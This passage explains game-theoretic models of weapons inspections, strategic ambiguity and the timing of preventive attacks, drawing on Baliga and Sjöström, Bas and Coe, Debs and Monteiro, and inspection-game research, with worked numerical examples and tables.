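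For 43 per cent of rivals to attack, those whose a is above 0.28 must attack and the rest must wait. A rival whose a is exactly 0.28 must do equally well by attacking or waiting, which determines how many developers are armed. Crazy developers always invest, and those that succeed make up 4 per cent of all developers. Let m be the share of developers that are normal and armed. This rival expects 0.28 − (0.04 + m) from attacking and −(0.04 × 1.2 + 0.2m) from waiting. These are equal when m is 0.36, so 40 per cent of developers are armed. Normal developers therefore invest with probability 0.36/(0.95 × 0.8), or about 0.47.

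In practice, a government need not decide at random whether to build. Baliga and Sjöström note that the result is much the same if each developer knows its own cost and the rival doesn't. A developer then builds only if its cost is low, and the rival remains unsure which kind of developer it faces. *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War* reaches a related result for states that invest in arms and then bargain. The states start with no private information, but each has an incentive to keep the other unsure of its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

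### Who gains from doubt

The table compares disclosure and ambiguity at normalised costs of 0.43 and 0.40. It leaves out the small cost of inspections.

| | Disclosure, cost 0.43 | Ambiguity, cost 0.43 | Disclosure, cost 0.40 | Ambiguity, cost 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer is armed | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Rival attacks | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Rival attacks an armed developer | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
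| Rival attacks an unarmed developer | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Dove's expected loss | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Normal developer's expected loss | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

At a cost of 0.43, ambiguity halves the number of armed developers but makes attacks more common. In this case, inspections help prevent war but worsen the spread of weapons.

Hawks and doves would not act on information about the developer's weapons. They only want fewer developers to be armed, so they prefer ambiguity. Opportunists could use the information, but at this cost even they prefer ambiguity. The opportunist with the most to gain from disclosure has a = 0.28, and expects −0.12 under ambiguity and 0.2 × 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.144 under disclosure.

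A rival can gain from knowing less because it can't promise to leave a developer alone after finding it unarmed. If it forgoes inspections, it spares some unarmed developers that it would otherwise have attacked, which gives them less reason to arm.

The developer in this example would prefer disclosure. Under ambiguity, rivals with *a* between 0.28 and 0.75 attack armed developers that they would have left alone if they had known about the weapons. Rivals with *a* between 0 and 0.28 make the opposite mistake and spare unarmed developers. The developer loses more from the first mistake than it gains from the second. Baliga and Sjöström show that with other numbers the gain can exceed the loss. But a developer that prefers disclosure can't achieve it by displaying its weapons, because the rival would take it for a crazy developer.

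At a cost of 0.40, the probability of an attack under ambiguity falls to 0.40, and a rival with *a* = 0.4 is indifferent between attacking and waiting. The same calculation as before puts the share of armed developers at 55 per cent. The indifferent rival now expects a payoff of −0.15 under ambiguity and −0.12 under disclosure, so it prefers disclosure. So does every other opportunist with *a* between 0.25 and about 0.44, a range that covers a quarter of all opportunists. Ambiguity still prevents some arming, but no longer enough to make up for the mistakes these opportunists make under it.

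In this example, all rivals prefer ambiguity only if the normalised cost is above about 0.417. The conventional case for inspections can apply from 0.45, so the range in which ambiguity benefits them all is narrow. Below 0.35, weapons are so cheap that every rival invests even under ambiguity.

Under ambiguity, export controls that raised the cost from 0.40 to 0.43 would reduce the share of armed developers from 55 to 40 per cent. They would also increase the probability of an attack from 0.40 to 0.43, because rivals would have less to fear.

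### Tough and conciliatory messages

When the cost is 0.40, some rivals want inspections and others do not, so their messages can carry information. Baliga and Sjöström find an equilibrium in which some opportunists send a *tough* message, which amounts to a demand for inspections, and all other rivals send a *conciliatory* one.

After a tough message, every developer invests. Armed developers then admit inspectors, unarmed developers refuse, and the rival attacks only those that refuse. After a conciliatory message, no developer admits inspectors, and normal developers invest with probability below one.

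Solving the equations for this example gives the following results:

- Opportunists with a between about 0.14 and 0.57 send the tough message. They make up 11 per cent of rivals.
- After a conciliatory message, normal developers invest with probability 0.81 and the rival attacks 40 per cent of the time.
- Overall, 67 per cent of developers are armed and the probability of an attack is 0.38.

Doves and hawks both send the conciliatory message because both want the developer to stay unarmed, doves for their own safety and hawks to have an easier victim. The message therefore does not show that the rival is peaceful. If hawks are too common, the developer arms whatever the rival says and the arrangement breaks down. In this example, hawks make up about 38.5 per cent of hawks and doves combined, and the normalised cost must be above that share, or about 0.385. It must also be below 0.417, because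 otherwise nobody would ask for inspections.

No type of rival does worse in this equilibrium than under full disclosure, since any type could get the same result by sending the tough message. But most do worse than under full ambiguity. A dove loses 0.17 instead of 0.15, and only the quarter of opportunists who already preferred disclosure are better off. Most of these opportunists would not have attacked under ambiguity. Once they ask for inspections, a conciliatory message is more likely to come from an attacker, so more developers arm. In this example, giving a rival the option to demand inspections leads to more arming even when the rival doesn't use it.

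A normal developer loses 0.79 in this equilibrium, compared with 0.80 under full ambiguity and 0.77 under disclosure. Baliga and Sjöström prove that if inspections cost little enough, every equilibrium of their game is equivalent to disclosure, ambiguity or this mixture.

### When arsenals are fixed

Their work builds on Sobel's *How (and When) to Communicate with Enemies* (1992), which considers two states whose stocks of weapons are fixed. An attack succeeds if the attacker has the larger stock, and a failed attack is very damaging. A state may therefore choose not to attack if it doesn't know how many weapons its enemy has.

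Suppose only one of the two states can attack, and each state's stock is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The attacker gains 1 if it wins and loses 9 if it fails. With a stock of 80, it would win with probability 0.8, but its expected payoff would be 0.8 − 1.8 = −1. It attacks only if its stock is above 90, so the probability of an attack is 0.1.

If the other state can prove the size of its stock, it does so when it has more than 90, because fewer than one attacker in ten could beat it. A silent state then has at most 90, so attackers with more than 81 are willing to attack it. States with between 81 and 90 then disclose too, and the process continues until silence offers no protection. The attacker then always knows whether it would win, and the probability of an attack rises to 0.5.

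Sobel concludes that when either state may attack, the ability to prove their strength makes both worse off, judged before they learn how strong they are. Each strong state protects itself by disclosing its strength, but this exposes those weaker than itself. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, developers can respond to exposure by building weapons, so disclosure affects the number of weapons as well as the number of attacks. Silence can persist in their model, but not in Sobel's, because theirs includes a crazy type.

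### Capabilities that stop working when revealed

Baliga and Sjöström assume that a weapon is just as useful after inspectors have seen it. This is roughly true of a nuclear bomb, but not of a flaw in an enemy's software, which the enemy can repair once it knows about the flaw. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, call such capabilities *clandestine*. A state can't deter anyone with a capability it keeps secret. If it merely claims to have one, its adversary may not believe it, and if it proves the claim, the adversary may be able to make the capability useless.

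In the disclosure equilibrium, at a cost of 0.43, an armed developer that admits inspectors loses 0.31 on average. If it refused, the rival would think it was unarmed and attack half the time, and the developer would lose 0.5 on average. But the developer would rather hide its weapon if showing it had more than about a 27 per cent chance of letting the rival find a countermeasure that left the developer no better off than an unarmed one.

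Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that before states reveal a capability, they should consider whether they have other ways to do the same job and how easily the adversary could respond. They test this in *Conceal or Reveal?* (2020) on American efforts to find Soviet missile submarines. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long explains that in the 1960s the United States had no good substitute for the warning it got from tracking these submarines, and thought that the Soviet Union could easily respond. It therefore kept its success secret, until the spy John Walker and his accomplices gave it away. The Soviet Union then moved its submarines closer to home and armed them with longer-range missiles.

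By the 1980s, the United States had regained some of this ability and believed that the Soviet Union would have great difficulty building quieter submarines. American admirals now discussed the subject openly in Congress, which Long considers fairly effective in showing Soviet leaders that they could not catch up. The case fits the argument well, but it is only one case, and the United States had less to hide because Soviet spies had already discovered the earlier capability.

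A state may also be able to show what a capability does without revealing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests that a navy could convince others it can hit ships from far away without revealing the missile's technical details. Green and Long think the United States did something similar in the 1980s, when it let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft worked but apparently fed it false information about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft. However, the account of the deception comes largely from one of its organisers, and the lack of a countermeasure could also mean that stealth was hard to counter.

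Long argues that revealing a capability in a crisis may gain a state only a couple of years, because the adversary can back down, fix the weakness and return. He sees more benefit in revealing it during a long peacetime competition, when it can affect what the adversary decides to build.

A developer may have another reason for secrecy if it expects to fight. Lindsey (2018) argues in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that an uninformed opponent may choose the wrong military strategy. Both strong and weak states can benefit from that mistake, and the advantage in battle is sometimes worth more than anything they could gain in negotiations by revealing the truth.

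### Is the rival fearful or opportunistic?

The effect of inspections on arming depends on whether the rival's motive is fear or greed. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces the distinction between these two motives for war back to Thucydides and Hobbes.

Complete knowledge prevents arming altogether when the rival is fearful, in the models of Jelnov and colleagues and of Debs and Monteiro, so doubt could not reduce arming further. When the rival is opportunistic, complete knowledge raises the share of armed developers from 40 to 80 per cent in the example above.

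Whether inspection causes more arming depends mostly on what the rival would do to a developer it knew to be unarmed. If the rival would leave that developer alone, inspection protects the unarmed and gives others a reason not to build, but if it would attack, inspection gives developers a reason to arm. The rival's assurances are little help, since an aggressive rival has the same reason to sound peaceful as a peaceful one. Its treatment of states that inspectors have already cleared is probably better evidence, although a new government may have different aims.

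A developer may not know which kind of rival it faces, or may face both, as Saddam Hussein did. Baliga and Sjöström consider adding "tough doves" to their model. These rivals are fearful in the sense used here, because they would attack an armed developer but not an unarmed one. An armed developer would then have reason to hide its weapons even if displaying them did not make it look crazy. An unarmed developer would still have to worry about opportunists. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* studies a state with two adversaries, one that would attack if the state were weak and another that would attack if the state were developing a strong capability. Whether the state can remain ambiguous depends on how aggressive the adversaries are and how good their intelligence is.

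Whether inspection causes more arming also depends on how well a finished weapon deters attack. Baliga and Sjöström expect few or no hawks if the weapon is nuclear, because hardly anyone would attack a nuclear-armed state without strong evidence that it was about to share its weapons with terrorists. Visible weapons then protect very well against an opportunist, so a developer has a strong reason to arm under full disclosure.

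The effect of inspection on arming also depends on whether the rival can discover the work before it is complete. In Baliga and Sjöström's model it cannot, because the investment succeeds or fails before inspectors arrive, and they report only whether there is a weapon. The deterrence that Debs and Monteiro describe depends on the rival seeing the investment in time to attack. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real weapons programmes have several steps, and that a state may be vulnerable when it has completed only some of them. If inspectors could see those steps, a developer could no longer escape an opportunist by arming unseen, and trying to arm could also expose it to attack by a fearful rival.

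## How does verification change the timing of a preventive attack?

So far we have assumed that the rival decides only once whether to attack or wait. In practice, it can wait this year and attack next year, so what it learns affects the timing of an attack as well as its likelihood. A rival may attack even if it knows exactly how far the developer has got.

### Proof of progress and the commitment problem

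War destroys things that both sides value, so both should prefer some peaceful settlement to fighting. James Fearon argued in 1995 that states may fail to reach one even when neither has secrets, because a state that is growing stronger cannot commit to keeping today's bargain later. In his model, the declining state fights to avoid the peace terms it would have to accept later, not because it expects the other state to attack.

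Robert Powell gave the argument a more general form in 2006. The most a rising state can offer this year is everything in dispute, and next year it will insist on at least what it could then win by fighting. If that amount grows in a single year by more than the cost of a war, no offer is large enough and the declining state attacks. (This assumes that neither side discounts the future much.)

Suppose the developer and its rival share a benefit worth 1 a year. The rival would win a war with probability 0.8 today, but only 0.5 once the developer has its weapon. The winner takes the whole benefit for good, and each side loses the equivalent of 0.05 a year by fighting. If the weapon will be ready next year, the rival's chance of winning is about to fall by 0.3, which is three times the two sides' combined loss from fighting, so it attacks. If the same decline took six years, at 0.05 a year,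 the developer could avoid war by compensating the rival each year.

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) adds uncertainty about when the shift will happen. The rival in the example gets 0.8 − 0.05 = 0.75 a year by fighting. Until the weapon is ready, the developer can offer the rival the whole benefit, so the rival gains up to 0.25 by waiting a year. Once the weapon is ready, the rival gets 0.55 a year, since the developer would rather concede that much than fight. The rival then permanently loses 0.2 a year compared with fighting earlier, a loss worth 2 at a discount rate of 10 per cent. The rival therefore attacks if the yearly chance of completion is above 0.25/2, or 12.5 per cent. If the weapon reduced the rival's chance of winning by less than 0.1, the total cost of war, the rival would not attack however close the developer was.

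Inspectors can confirm how far the developer has got, but not how it will behave once armed. If they report that the weapon will be ready next year, the rival raises its estimate far above 12.5 per cent and attacks. Proof of progress can therefore cause an attack, even though both sides would prefer a lasting agreement.

Bas and Coe illustrate the commitment problem with the Musket Wars in New Zealand, which began early in the 19th century. Maori tribes on the northern coast got guns from European traders first and attacked tribes that had none. Everyone could see that European ships would soon trade elsewhere too, so nobody had to uncover a secret programme to foresee that other tribes would get guns. Bas and Coe read the raids as preventive, but tribes that simply wanted land and captives while they had the advantage would have behaved in much the same way.

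### How long a rival waits

The following example uses invented numbers and is not a published model. A developer starts far from completing a weapon, and its rival knows this. The developer moves from far to near at a rate of 10 per cent a year, and from near to completion at 30 per cent a year. The rival sees a completed weapon at once but cannot see the move from far to near. As in the near/far example, the rival loses 4 if it attacks and 10 if the developer completes the weapon. The rival discounts future losses at 10 per cent a year.

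Delaying an attack for a year saves the rival 10 per cent of 4, or 0.4, but it risks a loss of 10 instead of 4, a difference of 6, if the developer finishes in the meantime. The rival therefore attacks once the yearly chance of completion exceeds 0.4/6, or 6.7 per cent. A near developer finishes at a rate of 30 per cent a year, so the rival attacks when it believes the probability that the developer is near has reached 0.067/0.3, or about 0.22.

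If μ is that belief, it changes each year at the rate

μ′ = (1 − μ)(0.1 − 0.3μ).

The 0.1 term raises the rival's belief that the developer is near, because far developers become near over time. The 0.3μ term lowers it, because near developers tend to finish, so each year without a weapon is some evidence that the developer is still far. The belief rises ever more slowly towards one third, and the rival attacks when it reaches 0.22, after about 4.2 years.

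Of 100 such developers, 16 have finished by then, 19 are near finishing and 65 are still far from it. The rival attacks the 84 that have not finished, and 78 per cent of its attacks hit developers that are still far from finishing.

An unverified statement does not change the date of the attack. If a developer says in year 4 that it is still far from completing the technology, the rival's belief that it is no longer far stays at about 0.22. The rival in Bas and Coe's model also ignores such messages. If inspectors confirm in year 4 that the developer is still far, this belief falls to zero and starts to rise again, so the attack moves to about year 8.2.

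Under continuous inspection, the rival attacks as soon as the developer becomes near, which takes 10 years on average. However, 35 of the 100 developers become near before year 4.2, so the attack on them comes earlier than it would without inspection. Of these, 16 would otherwise have finished their weapons and 19 would have been near when the rival attacked in year 4.2. The other 65 gain 10 years on average.

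A far developer may prefer to admit inspectors as rarely as possible. It can wait until an attack is almost due, admit them, and do so again 4.2 years later. A near developer refuses inspection, and the rival attacks it. The table compares this schedule with yearly and continuous inspection.

| Inspections | Developers that finish (of 100) | Attacked while near | Attacked while far | Average year of attack | Rival's expected loss |
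|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 19 | 65 | 4.2 | 3.43 |
| Every 4.2 years | 46 | 54 | 0 | 12.3 | 3.00 |
| Every year | 14 | 86 | 0 | 10.5 | 2.32 |
| Continuous | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 2.00 |

Occasional inspections nearly triple the number of developers that finish. After each clean result, the rival waits another 4.2 years, and some developers pass through both stages in that time. The rival still does better than with no inspections, because it no longer attacks developers that are far from finishing and its losses come later.

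These dates depend heavily on the rival's discount rate. At 5 per cent, the rival gains less by waiting and attacks an uninspected developer after only 1.4 years. At 15 per cent or more, its belief never reaches the trigger, so it never attacks without inspections. It would still attack a developer that inspectors found to be near, unless its discount rate were above 45 per cent. Between 15 and 45 per cent, continuous inspection therefore makes an attack certain when there would otherwise be none. This is a more extreme version of what happens at p = 0.3 in the one-date game.

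The example also assumes that an attack ends the programme for good. If an attack only sent the developer back to the far stage, the rival would not attack even a programme at the near stage. The rival would expect to lose 7.5, after discounting, by leaving the programme alone, and 7.75 by attacking it: 4 immediately and 3.75 from the restarted programme.

### What a long silence means

The timing example resembles Bas and Coe's 2016 model, which also divides a weapons programme into two stages that the rival cannot see directly. In each period, the rival's intelligence services may discover which stage the programme has reached. If they report the first stage, the rival's belief that the programme has reached the second falls to zero, as it does after a clean inspection. If they report the second stage, the rival attacks immediately. If the rival goes long enough without any report, it may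 attack on suspicion alone.

If the second stage takes at least as long as the first on average, a rival that sees neither a report nor a weapon for long enough becomes almost certain that the programme is in its second stage. If the second stage is quicker, many of the programmes that reach it soon finish, so a long silence suggests that the developer is stuck in the first. With yearly chances of 10 per cent of completing the first stage and 30 per cent of completing the second, their formula shows that the rival's belief that the programme is in its second stage never exceeds 0.26, so a rival whose trigger was above 0.26 would never attack on suspicion. This maximum is lower than the one third in the timing example because the formula allows a programme to pass both stages in a single period.

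A rival that waits for proof before attacking also takes a risk. Suppose that a developer in the second stage has a 30 per cent chance of finishing each year, and that if it doesn't finish, the rival has a 60 per cent chance of finding out which stage the developer is in. If the rival attacks only when it has proof, the developer has a 42 per cent chance of finishing before the rival attacks.

Bas and Coe conclude that better monitoring may encourage the spread of nuclear weapons. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a summary of their article, explains that a well-informed rival is more likely to catch an advanced programme, but also more likely to notice that a programme has made little progress. The rival may then relax and give the developer time to succeed. This also happens in the timing example when inspections take place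 every 4.2 years.

The summary also reports statistical evidence from 219 cases. In peacetime, a preventive attack followed in about 6 per cent of cases when estimates put success less than four years away, compared with 1.9 per cent when it was further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than 14 times as likely when success seemed near. This fits the prediction that rivals wait until completion seems close. But at these rates there were at most about 13 attacks, so a few cases could change the first comparison considerably. A government that already wants to attack may also favour intelligence that makes the danger seem close.

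Bas and Coe (2012) apply similar reasoning to the first Soviet atomic bomb. In the late 1940s, American intelligence expected a Soviet test by 1953 and thought one in 1951 or 1952 unlikely, but the Soviet Union tested its bomb in August 1949. If American leaders thought they had several more years, they could put off both a preventive war and the military build-up it would have required. They began a large build-up only after the test and completed it in about two years.

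Two other common explanations for why the United States did not attack are that it had too few troops, planes and bombs, and that its leaders thought such a war immoral. Bas and Coe acknowledge that their model cannot show which explanation is right. They argue only that a government that expected to have more time would also have left its forces unprepared and aired moral doubts.

They also report that the Soviet Union delayed its test until it had enough material for more bombs, because it might have been vulnerable to attack just after revealing the first. In the timing example, the rival sees the weapon as soon as it exists, but a real developer may hide its success until it can defend itself, which leaves the rival even less time to act.

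### A developer that responds

The timing example assumes that the developer carries on regardless of what the rival will do, so under continuous inspection every programme ends in an attack. A government that foresaw this might never start a programme, or might stop just short of the stage that brings an attack. The example therefore leaves out deterrence, the main way inspection could prevent attacks altogether.

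Debs and Monteiro's model centres on this choice. The developer can invest in a weapon, but the weapon arrives only in the next period, which gives the rival time to attack first and prevent it. The rival detects an investment with probability s and never has a false alarm. Detection therefore proves that the developer is arming, but if the rival detects nothing, the developer may still be arming.

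The formulas in Debs and Monteiro's appendix compare the effect of the weapon, E, with the cost of a preventive war, C, and the cost of the investment, k. E is what the developer gains from the weapon in later bargaining, and the rival loses the same amount.

- If E is no greater than k, the weapon is not worth building. The developer does not invest and there is no war.
- If E is greater than k but no greater than C, an attack is not worthwhile. The developer arms in peace.
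- If E is greater than both, the outcome depends on detection. An undetected investment succeeds only if the rival also refrains from attacking on suspicion, so the developer's expected gain is at most (1 − s)E. If this is no greater than k, the developer does not invest and the rival does not attack.

In the remaining case, the weapon is worth building, an attack is worthwhile and detection is too unreliable to deter investment. The developer then invests some of the time. The rival attacks whenever it detects an investment, and sometimes when it detects none.

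With invented values of 0.3 for E, 0.1 for C and 0.06 for k, the formulas give the results below.

| Chance of detecting an investment | Developer invests | Rival attacks | Share of attacks on developers that are not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 43% |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 11% |
| 0.8 or more | 0 | 0 | – |

Below a detection rate of 0.8, better detection makes attacks rarer and more accurate, but investment more common. The rival becomes less willing to attack developers it has not caught, so more developers risk investing. At 0.8, developers stop investing and the rival never attacks. In the timing example, by contrast, perfect information leads the rival to attack every developer.

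The better prediction depends on whether the developer can still stop. A government deciding whether to start a programme can respond to the threat of detection. But a well-advanced programme may be hard to abandon in a way the rival can verify, and in that case the timing example is more accurate.

In the longer version of Debs and Monteiro's game, an attack prevents the developer from arming for only N periods, after which it can try again. They call N the effectiveness of the attack. More effective attacks fall mostly on states that are not arming. The table uses a detection rate of 0.5 and a discount rate of 10 per cent. The weapon now has an effect of 0.3 in every period, the investment costs 1 and a war costs 0.5.

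| Periods without arming after an attack (N) | Developer invests | Rival attacks | Share of attacks on developers that are not arming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 82% |
| 9 | 0.06 | 0.41 | 90% |

A strike that keeps a state unarmed for nine years is worth making on much weaker suspicion than one that keeps it unarmed for one. Developers therefore invest less often, and the rival detects fewer investments. But the rival still attacks 39 per cent of the developers it has not caught, because that rate depends on how tempting the weapon is to the developer, not on how well attacks work. Hardly any of those developers are now arming, so most attacks are mistakes.

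Inspections that reliably detected investment would prevent these mistakes. In this version of the game, a detection rate of about 0.7 is enough to deter the developer, whatever the value of N. A rival with very effective weapons has particular reason to want inspections, because without them it is likely to attack states that are not investing.

### Secret advances and bargains

A programme involves many decisions, and the developer can speed up or stop at any point. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two equal states that can each build one unit of arms per period and attack at any time. In the simplest version, an attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many arms as its victim. Each state sees what the other has built only after deciding whether to build.

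Both states build arms until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs m times as many arms as its opponent to win, each state stops at the smallest whole number of units above 1/(m − 1). That is one unit when m is 3, three when m is 1.5, and eleven when m is 1.1. If the states value conquest enough and the build-up would cost too much, they may fight at the outset instead.

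Fearon finds that the stable level of arms is higher when states can build more before the other side reacts. At m = 1.5, each state needs more than two units if a secret advance can add one, and more than four if it can add two. More frequent inspections can reveal a secret advance while there is still time to respond (the *response window*), which can let both sides stop at a lower level of arms.

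The developer can also bargain. In a separate paper on agreements to stop nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe argue that a deal is possible only if there would be damaging conflict without one. Deals are most likely either early in a programme or late in it, when the rival believes that the developer is close to success. A late deal is more generous, so a developer that expects one will refuse an early deal and continue its work.

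Such a developer may want to prove that it is near, because the proof could bring a better offer instead of an attack. This is risky, since the rival enforces a late deal by threatening immediate conflict. Debs and Monteiro also argue that preventive war becomes more attractive if the rival has to keep making concessions to stop the developer from arming, because war would disarm the developer without those concessions.

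### Races that either side can end

When two states are both developing the technology, each has a reason to fear the other. In Bas and Coe's 2012 model, war can break out before either side has the weapon. A state may attack if it expects to fall behind, especially if it thinks that whoever succeeds first will go to war to protect its lead. Bas and Coe suggest that this helps explain the 1967 war between Israel and Egypt, which is usually cited as an example of preemption, but they acknowledge that historians dispute the evidence.

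Preventive wars should be rare if nobody knows what the next technology will do, because most new technologies do not change the balance of power much. By the same reasoning, a convincing demonstration that a technology is decisive could give one side a motive to attack while both are still years from a usable weapon.

Economists have studied how secrecy affects the length of a race that either side can end. In *Preemption Games with Private Information*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011) consider two firms whose inventions improve at random. Each firm can patent its invention at any time, which ends the race, and the firm that patents first has an advantage. Each firm knows the value of its own invention but not its competitor's.

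A firm patents once the value of its invention passes a threshold, and this threshold falls over time. At first, the firm thinks that its competitor has little to patent, so it can wait for improvements. As time passes, it becomes more worried that the competitor is about to patent and settles for a less valuable invention.

For example, suppose that each firm makes one improvement a year on average, worth 1 on average, and that the loser gets nothing. Research has no running cost and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If the sizes of the improvements follow an exponential distribution, Hopenhayn and Squintani's equations put the threshold at about 10 at the start, roughly what a firm without a competitor would wait for. In the long run, it falls to about 0.9. (They assume that payoffs have an upper limit, so these figures are approximate.)

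If both firms can see each other's progress, the race ends sooner on average. Each firm would patent a little earlier to avoid losing, and since both know this, they patent even earlier. In the example, the race ends by the time their two inventions are together worth about 1.8. Secrecy slows this because neither firm can tell whether the other is about to patent.

This seems to contradict the timing example, where continuous inspection delays the attack from year 4.2 to year 10 on average. But a firm ends the patent race to profit from its own progress, while a preventive attacker acts because of the developer's progress, so proof that the developer is far from finishing gives the attacker a reason to wait. The firms also start out alike and either can patent first, whereas only the rival can attack in the timing example, so it doesn't need to act before someone else does.

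As in the patent race, a state that cannot see its rival's progress becomes more willing to act as time passes. If two states are racing and each could gain by striking first, openness about progress might shorten the race, as it does for the firms. Even then, an attacker suffers losses and may fail, while a patent gives its owner a certain reward. Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, finds that the motive to move first is stronger when a competitor's decisive step is hidden. This would apply to a state that could secretly begin producing a weapon, but hardly to a bombing raid, which is difficult to hide.

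## How accurate must inspections be, and what do they give away?

So far, inspectors in the near/far example have always discovered the truth. Suppose now that they detect a near developer with probability β and never report a far one as near. (This β is unrelated to the β in the models of Jelnov and colleagues.) An attack still lowers the developer's payoff by 6 and an inspection by 1, and the rival still attacks if it believes the chance that the developer is near is above 0.4.

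### What a clean report is worth

If both types open their facilities, inspectors catch a share pβ of all developers and clear the rest. The cleared group includes the near developers that the inspectors missed, so after a clean report the rival's belief is

p(1 − β)/(1 − pβ).

At p = 0.5, this belief drops to 0.4 when β is 1/3. Out of 100 developers, 50 are near, and the inspectors catch 17 of them. The 33 they miss make up 40 per cent of the 83 developers with clean reports. Inspectors can therefore miss two near developers in three and still prevent an attack after a clean report, because the rival's initial belief was only slightly above the threshold for attacking. At p = 0.8, β has to be 5/6, so the inspectors can miss only 13 of the 80 near developers.

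A near developer may also let such inspectors in. At p = 0.5, the rival attacks any developer that refuses, so a near developer loses 6 by refusing. By opening, it loses 1, plus another 6 with probability β, so it opens as long as β is below 5/6. When β is between 1/3 and 5/6, both types open, and the rival learns nothing from the invitation, only from the report. Above 5/6, near developers refuse, so opening proves that the developer is far, as it does when inspection is perfect.

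The table shows what happens to 100 developers at p = 0.5.

| | Near, attacked | Near, left alone | Far, attacked | Rival's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No inspections | 50 | 0 | 50 | 4.0 |
| β = 0.2 | 43 | 7 | 40 | 4.0 |
| β = 0.4 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 3.8 |
| β = 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 3.2 |
| β = 0.8 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 2.6 |
| β = 0.9 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |

At β = 0.2, a clean report is too weak to protect anyone reliably. Five near developers in six open, and the rival attacks 79 per cent of those that the inspectors clear. From 1/3 upwards, far developers are safe, and so are the near ones that slip through. A near developer gains most from mediocre inspectors: at β = 0.4 it loses 3.4 on average instead of 6. (There is also an equilibrium in which nobody opens, but only if the rival treats an invitation as a sign of guilt. That would be odd, since far developers have more to gain from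 inspection.)

With these numbers and p = 0.8, near developers stop opening to inspection at the same accuracy that makes a clean report reassuring, 5/6. Below that, the rival cannot trust every clean report. At β = 0.6, for example, 33 of the 80 near developers and all 20 far ones open, and the rival attacks 58 per cent of those with clean reports. A far developer loses 4.5 on average, even though the inspectors never accuse it.

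Repeated visits can make up for poor inspectors. Five independent visits, each with β = 1/3, together have an 87 per cent chance of catching a near developer, which is enough to make it refuse if the five together still lower its payoff by only 1. But if inspectors miss the workshop because they are never let into the right building, five visits are no more likely to find it than one.

### False alarms

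Inspectors may also wrongly accuse a far developer, with probability f. A clean report is then slightly weaker evidence that a developer is far, because some far developers no longer get one. At p = 0.5, the β needed to prevent an attack after a clean report is 1/3 + 2f/3, so a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent raises the required β from 0.33 to 0.40.

The larger effect is on developers that the rival would otherwise have left alone. Suppose p is 0.3, inspection is compulsory, β is 0.6 and f is 0.1. Out of 100 developers, the inspectors accuse 18 of the 30 near ones and 7 of the 70 far ones. An accused developer is near with probability 18/25, or 0.72, so the rival attacks all 25. Without inspectors it would have attacked nobody, so the inspection causes attacks on seven far developers.

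When near developers are rare, most accusations are false. With the same inspectors, the rival's belief after an accusation reaches 0.4 only if p is at least 0.1. If p is lower, the rival does best to ignore the accusation.

A stricter test catches more violations but also leads to more false accusations. Repeating a test also raises the chance of a false accusation. With a 10 per cent false-alarm rate per visit, a far developer has a 41 per cent chance of being falsely accused at least once in five independent visits. Far developers may therefore refuse inspections. If refusing leads to an attack only half the time, they prefer to refuse once the overall chance of a false accusation is above one third.

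### How often inspectors must look

In the near/far example, the developer's progress is fixed and inspectors can only discover it. In an *inspection game*, by contrast, a player decides whether to break a rule, and an inspector with limited resources tries to deter violations. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) traces the subject to arms-control problems of the 1960s and surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious studies, according to *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004).

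Suppose a violator gains g if it escapes detection and loses b if inspectors catch it, while compliance brings 0. If the detection probability is D, a violation brings g(1 − D) − bD on average. This is negative, and the violator prefers to comply, when D is greater than

g/(g + b).

To deter cheating, inspectors need to catch only one violation in ten if the penalty is nine times the gain, but nine in ten if the gain is nine times the penalty. A technology that people describe as decisive is closer to the second case.

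Inspectors who cannot visit every site should choose sites at random, since a violator that knows their route will use a site they won't visit. If they visit one of ten sites, they have a one in ten chance of catching a violation at a single site, which deters it only if b is more than 9g. If they visit four, b only has to be more than 1.5g. Avenhaus applies the same idea to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, checking one passenger in 20 makes fare-dodging no cheaper, on average, than buying a ticket.

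False alarms can also discourage inspection. If all the inspected parties comply, an inspector can find only false alarms, which are a nuisance, so it would rather not look. The parties would then start to cheat. Avenhaus shows that an inspector can avoid this problem by announcing its testing policy in advance and binding itself to carry it out. An agency with a fixed budget and a schedule of visits comes close to doing so.

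Detection also has to come early enough to be useful. *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the longest acceptable delay the *critical time*. For nuclear material, this depends on how long a state would need to turn it into the metal parts of a bomb. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) reports International Atomic Energy Agency figures that range from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium.

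Suppose that an audit at the end of each year finds any violation, and that a violator gains steadily until it is caught. One reliable visit in the middle of the year halves the gain, because the violator has six months whether it starts in January or waits for the inspectors to leave and starts in July. If the violator cannot tell when the check takes place, as with a remote sensor, the best random timing cuts its expected time before detection to about 0.37 of a year, or just under four and a half months. Either delay would be acceptable for low-enriched uranium but far too long for metallic plutonium.

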